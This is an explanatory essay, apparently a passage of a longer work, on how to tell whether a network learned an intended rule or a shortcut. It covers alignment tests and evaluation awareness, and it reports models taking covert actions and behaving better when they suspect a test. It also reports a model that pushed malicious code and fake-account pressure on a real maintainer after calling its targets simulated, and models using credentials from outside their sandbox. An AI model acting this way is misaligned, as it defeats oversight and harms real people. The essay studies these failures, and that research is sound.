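Before releasing a language model, developers give it opportunities to misbehave, such as a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, and count how often it misbehaves. A model that could tell these alignment tests from real use would get a perfect score by behaving well only when it suspected a test. The intended rule is to behave well everywhere, and the correlated solution is to behave well when a test seems likely. Either could cause misconduct in tests to fall sharply between two training stages or versions of a model.

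A model can learn the correlated solution without planning to deceive. If training rewards good conduct mostly in situations that resemble tests, the model may not carry that conduct over to others. The conflict inputs are situations in which the model could misbehave and doesn't suspect a test. They are hard to make because a tester usually has to invent the situation, and a capable model may recognize it as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This awareness sometimes shows in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and sometimes only in its activations.

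### Training against covert actions

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Their method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason from written principles before it acts. They tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

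After this training, the models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. Both changes could come from examining the situation more carefully, which makes a model more likely to notice an implausible detail or to notice that a rule forbids what it was about to do.

Schoen and colleagues therefore varied the model's reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning described the situation as an alignment test and more common when it didn't. This is evidence that recognizing a test causes better conduct, and the researchers concluded that it might explain part of the fall in covert actions.

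How much of an improvement is due to test recognition depends on how much recognition increased and how strongly it affects the model's conduct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model acts covertly in 2 per cent of the runs in which it recognises a test and in 14 per cent of the others. If recognition rises from 10 to 30 per cent of runs, the overall rate of covert action falls only from 12.8 to 10.4 per cent.

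The rate of covert action fell much more in o3, from 13 per cent of runs to 0.4 per cent. To explain the whole fall, o3 would have had to recognise the test in about 97 per cent of the runs in which it would otherwise have acted covertly. It could have done so without recognising most tests, because those runs were only about an eighth of the total. Recognition could be concentrated in those runs, since a scenario that tempts a model to break a rule may also look especially contrived. Counting how often the model mentions a test can't rule this out, because it may not mention every test it recognises.

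### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic tried to address cases where its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized a test without saying so by changing the model's activations. Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, found low rates of deception but couldn't rule out that they were partly due to the model recognizing tests, Fortune (2025) reported.

The Transformer news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. They became active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed these representations by steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern of activations while the model is running. The model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic's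 system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, covers the effects on both baited scenarios and longer, multi-turn audits.

The intervention shows that these representations affected conduct in some scenarios, but it is less certain that they did so by representing a test. A sense that something is fake or suspicious is also useful in real work, such as when an email asks an assistant to send money to a stranger. Suppressing it could make a model more gullible everywhere, and the extra misconduct would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Steering can also disturb a network in unrelated ways, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of suppressing other representations by a similar amount. Where suppression has no effect, the model may still recognise the test through a representation the researchers didn't find.

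Even if misconduct rises purely because the model no longer recognizes tests, the model may still have improved. The useful comparison is with the previous model. If the new model still behaves much better than the old one when its recognition of tests is suppressed, most of the improvement must have come from something other than that recognition.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, concludes in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that recognizing tests had some influence on the model's improved conduct but was not the main cause. Some tests give a model so little context that it could easily meet an identical situation in real use, and conduct improved on those too. His argument is sound for those tests, because a model can't behave differently in two situations that are identical to it. It is weaker for elaborate scenarios, which contain more clues that they are tests.

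For its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results from scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said it was in a test. According to the system card, which Willison quotes, it had probably also recognised the scenarios in runs where it didn't say so, since they were all variants of three stories.

### A model that had passed its tests

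Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did well on alignment tests. In its system card, Anthropic rates the model's conduct as roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. Anthropic also reports that the model often recognised tests and did not always mention it.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a series of hacking challenges in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had allowed internet access and turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created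 fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The earlier test scores had not predicted this, but that does not show that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests. A long, difficult hacking task differs from most alignment tests in other ways, and good conduct might not carry over to it even if the model had never recognised a test.

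The incident also shows that "recognising a test" can mean two beliefs with opposite effects. A model may think that someone is judging its conduct, which gives it a reason to behave well, or that the people around it are simulated, which gives it an excuse not to. Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", but they were real.

### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI replayed the incident with a simulator that had no internet access to examine whether the model had made an honest mistake. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers made such a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.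 They let the model continue the task in some runs and questioned it about the situation in others.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack or its preparations for it in all 25 runs. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

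Changing the evidence therefore changed the model's answers but not its behavior. This is a problem for any method that measures recognition by asking the model, because its answer may have little to do with what guides it during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar gaps in five of the six other models in their main comparison. The gap depended partly on the wording of the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

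The model's arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In 90 per cent of its answers to that question, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. The model also called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, without any new evidence.

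Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. If they are right, the model's plan partly determined what it said about its situation. A correlation between calling a target simulated and attacking it would then not show that believing the target was simulated caused the attack, or that correcting that belief would prevent the attack.

### The fall from 60 per cent to almost nothing

To measure how common the behaviour was, the researchers generated 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also classified the reasons models gave in their chains of thought for not going through with an attack.

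| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

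GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. Its score may reflect a lack of ability, and a more capable model with the same inclinations could score much higher. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached its limit on how much text it could process before the test was over.

The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is the sharpest change between versions. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in runs of the newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test recognition explains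 it.

By the same arithmetic as for o3, test recognition alone would have to prevent 99.5 per cent of the attacks that Mythos 5.1 would otherwise have made. If the new model were as inclined to attack as the old one, it would have to recognise the test in at least 60 per cent of all runs and almost never attack. This is demanding but possible for a model that often suspects it is being tested.

The reasons the newer models gave are only weak evidence that they had improved. A model would write that an attack is out of scope whether it cared about staying in scope or had worked out what the testers were looking for.

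When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. This is higher than 2 per cent partly because a model can work out the purpose when asked without having noticed it during the task. Only recognition during the task can affect conduct, so the 45 per cent figure may overstate its influence, while the 2 per cent figure leaves out anything the model didn't write down.

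GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in about a third of all runs. It might have been more careful on the real internet, but its instructions put the targets of that code out of scope even in a simulation, so believing the results were fabricated doesn't fully excuse its attempts.

### Mythos 5.2

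Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In one test, the company placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also expressed more suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

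UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports even more suspicion in AISI's own testing, where a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Recognition alone could bring the sandbox figure from 39 down to 3.1 per cent only if it prevented about 92 per cent of violations. This would be possible if the model also suspected a test in 96 per cent of sandbox cases. However, a model that considers that it might be in a test does not necessarily believe that it is, and AISI measured this in a different setting.

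Anthropic also looked for signs inside the model that it recognised tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored how far internal awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts with a high score was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 36 for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the system card.

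This measure is closer to what matters than a count of how often the model mentions tests, because it concerns whether recognising a test affected what the model did. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect. A model that suspects a test may behave better, or it may take a risk because it thinks nothing is real, and both cases would count towards the 43 per cent.

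The two measurements show no simple relationship across models. From Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, test recognition that shaped a choice rose by seven percentage points, while sandbox violations hardly changed. But violations were already near 3 per cent, so they had little room to fall further. Comparing recognition on the same scale between Mythos 5 and the later models would be more informative, because that is where violations dropped sharply.

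There is a reasonable case that conduct did improve. The later Claude models did better than Mythos 5 both in Anthropic's sandbox and in AISI's hacking scenarios, and models would have to recognise tests very reliably for recognition to explain the whole difference in either. In the system card for another recent model, Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use but that recognition has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. A model that can tell the two apart does not necessarily act differently, just as a person who knows that a driving examiner is in the car may drive as usual.

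The case is weaker for predicting behavior in situations unlike any test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some context-specific misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Training could have removed most of the tendency to attack outsiders but left some that appears only when the model detects no sign that it is being observed.

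### Realistic tests, interventions and records of real use

A test that the model can't distinguish from real use would show whether its conduct has improved in the situation the test covers. Testers can check for this by mixing real and test transcripts and measuring how well the model tells them apart. If it does no better than guessing and no internal signal separates them either, recognition can't explain good conduct. Replays of real incidents are a good starting point because most of the details are genuine, but they aren't always convincing. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model suspected a simulation too often. Rare and extreme opportunities, such as a chance to copy a model's weights, are the hardest to make plausible.

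Interventions on a model can measure how much recognising a test affects its conduct, even if the test is not perfectly disguised. The most informative design would suppress recognition in both the older and the newer model on the same scenarios. If this raised the newer model's violations from 3 to 10 per cent and left the older model's at 39, about four fifths of the improvement would remain. If the newer model's rate rose to nearly 39 per cent, recognition would be the likely explanation, provided that suppressing unrelated representations had no such effect. The contrastive-belief test used on o3 instead changes what a model believes its grader wants.

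Records of real use avoid the problem of invented situations, but most contain no opportunity for the misconduct in question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, largely from internal testing and training, for signs that the company's models had reached the internet. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found four incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all already known, and no others as serious. Four in 481 million is a far lower rate than AISI's 9 in 43, but few of those transcripts came from a hard hacking task with a live internet connection.

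In all four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Models also suspect a simulation in ordinary work. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic. When a model mistakes real use for a test, its good conduct shows no more than it would in an actual test.

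For common misconduct, such as using a password without permission, developers could compare two versions of a model on the same kinds of real task to see whether the improvement holds. Measuring rare misconduct would take far more data, just as only a large test is likely to include a rare conflict input. The developers' search would also have to detect the misconduct when it occurred.

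## Which evidence told the two apart

The sudden improvement alone did not show what the network had learned in any of the ten cases. Researchers needed other evidence to tell the possible solutions apart, and in the last case that evidence has done so only partly.

| Case | Jump | Rival solutions | Evidence that separated them | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with a shortcut | Accuracy rises to about 95% | Combining two inputs, or copying a third | Conflict inputs and a proof | Deeper networks and other optimisers |
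| Modular addition | Late rise on unseen sums | Rotation or midpoints, both correct | Altered activations; the exact form of the outputs | Whether these are two algorithms or one |
| Handwritten digits | Late rise on unseen images | A better representation, or a repaired readout | New readouts fitted before the jump | Which part of the recipe caused the delay |
| Two-step questions | Late rise on unseen pairs of facts | Finding the bridge, or answering without it | Isolated facts and new facts | Whether the "fake" network had a hidden bridge |
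| Permutations | Fall in loss | Merging moves, or finding parity separately | Probes, patching and longer sequences | How general the merging is |
| English questions | Late rise on conflict inputs only | Sentence structure, or word order | Conflict inputs across many seeds | Whether networks use a full grammatical tree |
| Attention to syntax | Steep fall in loss, then better grammar | The structure helps grammar, or both have a common cause | A penalty on the structure during training | How much harm the penalty did directly |
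| CoinRun | Reward becomes reliably high | Fetching the coin, or going right | Moving the coin | Whether the agent has a goal or a reflex |
| Maths and code | Scores rise | Solving problems, or recalling answers, changing tests and pleasing the grader | New problems, protected tests, changed beliefs | How far the findings extend to other models |
| Alignment tests | Misconduct falls sharply | Better conduct, or recognising tests | Partial evidence from suppressing recognition | How much improvement remains without recognition |

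When the candidate solutions gave different outputs for some inputs, researchers could usually tell which one the network had learned by making a simple change to the input, such as moving the coin in CoinRun. In modular addition, the candidate solutions gave the same output for every input, so researchers had to look inside the network.

### What each kind of evidence excludes

Each kind of evidence can give a false positive, which supports a wrong explanation, or a false negative, which counts against a correct one. The table orders the kinds of evidence by how far they narrow down which function a network has learned, from least to most.

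| Evidence | What a good result excludes | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The information is missing | Later layers ignore what the probe reads | The probe cannot read the format |
| Held-out accuracy | Memorisation, and rules that often disagree with the intended one | A shortcut that rarely disagrees | A poor readout hides what the network has learned |
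| Runs across seeds | A finding that holds for one lucky run | The data lead every run to the same shortcut | An average hides the runs that learned the rule |
| Intervention on activations | The output does not depend on those activations | The change acts through a pathway the network does not normally use | Other components compensate |
| Intervention on training | The structure and the ability merely appeared together | The intervention harms the ability directly | The network develops the ability another way |
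| Conflict inputs | The shortcut the tester had in mind | A different shortcut gives the same answers | Strange inputs confuse a network that has the rule |
| Transfer to new material | Solutions tied to the old material, including ones nobody named | The new material contains the same correlation | The network has the rule but cannot yet use the new material |

If the rival solutions compute the same function, as in modular addition, the bottom two kinds of evidence cannot tell them apart, and interventions become the strongest evidence available.

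Unlike the other evidence, runs across seeds show whether a finding about one network holds for the training method. A handful of runs is often too few. If a fifth of runs learn the shortcut, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of five runs will learn it and an 11 per cent chance that none of ten will.

When two internal changes happen at about the same time, researchers can separate them by intervening on training. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, did this for two changes that accompany grokking. One is neural collapse, in which the activations for examples of the same class gather tightly around their average. The other is flatness, which means that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Measures of both shifted sharply as a small transformer began to generalise on modular arithmetic. An image classifier generalised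 just as well when the researchers discouraged collapse, but discouraging flatness delayed generalisation, even in image and language models that do not normally grok.

The word "necessary" in their title is stronger than this result supports, since the penalty delayed generalisation and may have slowed learning in other ways. Measuring flatness also would not show whether a network had learned the intended rule or a shortcut that works equally well on held-out data.

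### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before they explain it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most, and then check that the simplified version still behaves like the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that the simplified version can match the original on familiar inputs but not on new ones.

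Researchers trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. These networks compare vectors to determine which earlier bracket to attend to. The researchers simplified a network by reducing these vectors to four dimensions in the second layer. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network's predictions almost exactly matched the original's. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. The simplified vectors seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lose finer detail.

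When the researchers instead made each position attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified network did slightly better than the original on nesting deeper than any in training. Someone who studied this version would have overestimated how general the original network's rule was, while someone who studied the four-dimensional version would have underestimated it.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on other programming languages, especially when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. But they found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, and they simplified only one component at a time in fairly small networks.

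Simplifying a network's activations may also favour shortcuts. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two strongest directions of its activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better than chance. A shortcut is often easier to learn than the intended rule, so an analysis of the strongest directions could find the shortcut and miss the rule in a network that had learned both. Comparing the simplified network with the original on conflict inputs would help to catch this.

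### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when an explanation matches a network on every possible input, other explanations may fit equally well. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of a mechanism likewise allow only one explanation.

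They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it by removing the rest of the network and running what was left. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

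The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. The number fell when a network had to compute several logical functions at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity, but the ambiguity remained. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

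Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that an explanation does not have to be unique, as long as it helps people predict and control the network. This is persuasive if the goal is to identify which function the network computes, since all 85 circuits compute XOR, but less so if someone plans to retrain or edit the network, because the explanations may then lead to different predictions.

The counts also need careful reading because some circuits may differ only by a superfluous connection, and a circuit that works alone may not be what produces the answer in the intact network. The researchers suggest a stricter standard, that an explanation also account for the parts it leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit is a weaker remedy because it still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and a one-unit difference in size is a poor reason to reject an entirely different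 algorithm.

### Finding an algorithm that is not there

Interventions on activations are meant to show which algorithm a network uses. Many are based on the theory of causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate step, such as finding Michelle before looking up her birth year, and searches for activations that correspond to this step. The researcher then replaces them with the activations the network produces on another question. If the network's answer always changes the way the algorithm's answer would, the algorithm counts as a description of the network.

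The relevant information may be spread over many units, so researchers train a map to locate it. The result depends on how complicated this map is allowed to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm can fit any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions, which are fairly mild, are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output.

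In their experiments, false positives appeared even in networks that could not do the task. The task was to read a sentence in which one of two people gives something away, and name the other person. With a complicated map, the researchers got perfect scores on language models whose weights were still random. Another model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but its score under the most complicated map was almost perfect from the start, so that score would not have shown when the model learned the algorithm. Scores under linear maps, which only combine activations in fixed proportions, followed the model's progress more closely.

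In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply that the theorem does not make the method useless. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm for which such a map exists, because the map gives control over the network's answers. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training.

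Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, with both pairs matching or both differing. If the child judges each pair and compares the results, the same method should work with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. The complicated maps fall short of this standard. When Sutter and colleagues tested one on names that were not in its training data, it scored low.

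Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully prevent misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an invented rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject a plural one. The paper still found activations in a language model that seemed to implement the rule. The map had combined two unrelated directions, one that separated men from women and one that controlled whether the verb was singular.

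In an invented example, the first coordinate records gender and the second controls the verb, which is plural when that coordinate is above zero. "The man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (1, −0.5), so both get singular verbs. A researcher then gives "the man" the value "the woman" has along the diagonal, the direction in which both coordinates rise equally, and changes nothing else. This moves "the man" to (0, 0.5), and its verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose it.

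In Llama 3.1 8B, researchers found two directions that seemed to hold the carried one in two-digit addition. Changing them could make the model answer 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64. But removing both directions lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, which suggests that it relied on them very little, though other components may have compensated. The model may also represent the carried one elsewhere, in a form that a linear map cannot find.

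Researchers disagree about how serious such illusions are. Makelov and colleagues described a related case, in which an intervention works through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway does not automatically make an explanation wrong, and that the explanation may still be useful for prediction and control. Sutter and colleagues argue that joining two causally unrelated features is wrong in any case. Their objection matters more for telling a rule from a shortcut, because a researcher could join unrelated features to "find" the intended rule in a network that had learned only the shortcut.

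### What a model learns next

If a good explanation should predict further learning, researchers can test a model by teaching it something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) do this with what they call an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. Unlike ordinary probing, this method involves briefly training the model on small new tasks and examining how it generalises.

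Researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly in systems it had not seen. A model could make such predictions using Newton's law of gravity, but it could also use geometric patterns, as Kepler did before Newton formulated that law. Accurate predictions therefore do not show which approach a model has learned.

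The researchers then gave the model new tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. A model that organised orbits by these quantities should have treated similar cases alike, but this one often gave different answers for similar cases and similar answers for very different ones. When the researchers trained it to predict the strength of gravity and fitted formulas to its predictions, they got a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Fitting formulas to the predictions of a comparison model that received the true quantities as inputs gave the correct law every time.

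The comparison is somewhat unfair. The comparison model was given the planet's mass, but the transformer could hardly have inferred it from positions, because a planet's own mass has little effect on its orbit. That does not explain why three of the five formulas left out the planet's distance from the sun, which can be inferred from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues took a model that predicted legal moves in the board game Othello and trained it to reconstruct the whole board. Its boards were often wrong, but they allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The model had apparently learned little about the board beyond what it needed to find the legal moves.

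This kind of test can expose a shortcut without conflict inputs for the original task, although the tester still has to specify the intended rule. It is also prone to false negatives, because further training changes the model, and the model may store the right information in a form it can't quickly use for the new task.

### A procedure for testing a jump

Suppose a company trains a network to flag invoices whose totals are wrong. One invoice in five has a wrong total, so a network that flags nothing is right 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy stays at 80 per cent for a long time, then jumps to 98. The company hopes the network has learned to add, but nearly all the wrong invoices came from one clerk, who wrote dates in an unusual format.

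1. Name the rivals. Here the network may add up the items, or it may flag the clerk's date format. It may also do both, with one usually outweighing the other.
2. Before running any test, write down where the rivals' predictions differ and what result would count for each. A correct invoice with the clerk's date format is a conflict input, and so is a wrong invoice with an ordinary date. Fixing a pass mark in advance, such as 18 out of 20, makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can reproduce and prove false.
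3. Test the conflict inputs. Include some correct invoices with a third date format, which neither rule should flag. If the network flags those too, unfamiliar dates may simply confuse it.
4. Intervene. Swap in activations from an invoice with the other date format and see whether the network becomes less certain. This can reveal that the date still influences a network whose answers are all correct. Check the result on invoices that played no part in finding the activations, and compare it with an equally large change in a random direction.
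5. Repeat the tests on networks trained from other seeds and on later checkpoints. The first network may be unusual, or it may still be changing.

Conflict inputs come before interventions partly because they are cheap. Their results also help the researcher to decide what needs explaining inside the network.

### Weighing the results in odds

Odds of 1:1 mean that two explanations are equally likely, and 18:1 that the first is eighteen times as likely as the second. Each new result multiplies the odds by

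(probability of the result if the network adds) ÷ (probability of the result if it uses the date).

If the odds between the two explanations start at 1:1 and the jump to 98 per cent had a probability of 0.3 under either one, the jump multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.3. That leaves them at 1:1, so the jump does not favour addition.

Now the network passes the test on correct invoices with the clerk's date format. Suppose a network that adds would pass with probability 0.9, since the unusual dates might cause an error, and a network that uses the date would pass with probability 0.05, since the tester might have prepared the invoices badly. The odds that the network adds rise to 0.9/0.05, or 18:1, a probability of about 95 per cent. If it had failed, the odds would have been 0.1/0.95, or about 1:9.5.

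The starting odds matter too. If the date rule had started out ten times as likely as addition, perhaps because it is much easier to learn, passing would have raised the odds in favor of addition to only 1.8:1.

If the network passes a second batch, the odds can be multiplied by 18 again, to 324:1, only if the two results are independent under each explanation. Suppose the tester used a program that changes the clerk's dates back to the ordinary format when it saves a file. The invoices are then no longer conflict inputs, and a network that uses the date will pass. A second batch from the same program will have the same flaw, so that network will pass again.

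If this flaw is the only way for the date rule to pass, the second result adds nothing in favour of addition. If instead the flaw has a probability of 0.03 and luck accounts for the rest of the 0.05, a network that uses the date passes both batches with a probability of about 0.03, because it is very unlikely to pass twice by luck. A network that uses addition passes both with probability 0.81, if its own results are independent. The odds are about 27:1, less than a tenth of the figure from simple multiplication. In general, the second factor has to use the probability of the second result given the first.

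A better second test would not share the first test's flaw. Wrong invoices with ordinary dates would work, because the tester does not have to edit the dates. In alignment testing, two staged scenarios may share a flaw if the model recognises both as tests, so a record of real use can add more evidence than another scenario.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

The calculation so far compares only two explanations. The network might instead check only the last digit of each total. If the errors are random, about a tenth of the wrong totals will have the right last digit by chance. The network would miss these, which are 2 per cent of all invoices, and score 98 per cent. It would also pass the tests involving dates as easily as a network that adds.

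One precaution is to reserve some probability for an unnamed alternative. Suppose the odds of addition, the date rule and the unnamed alternative start at 9:9:2. If the unnamed alternative, like addition, would pass the first date test with probability 0.9, a pass changes the odds to 8.1:0.45:1.8. Addition is then 18 times as likely as the date rule but only 3.6 times as likely as the two alternatives together. More date tests could never raise that second figure above 4.5, because they do not separate addition from the unnamed alternative.

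Finding the rival rule requires tests that work without guessing it first. Invoices from another company might contain different kinds of error, such as totals that are wrong by exactly 100. Comparing networks trained from different seeds can also help, because an invoice on which they disagree may be one where rules that nobody has identified give different answers. People who did not build the system may suggest other possible rules.

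The network's mistakes can also show which rule it uses. If it checks only the last digit, every wrong invoice it misses will have the correct last digit. If it adds but makes occasional random errors, only about one in ten of the missed invoices will. Ten misses that all have the correct last digit would be strong evidence that it checks only that digit, even if nobody had suspected this rule. The researcher should still confirm it on new invoices, because a search through enough mistakes will always turn up some pattern.
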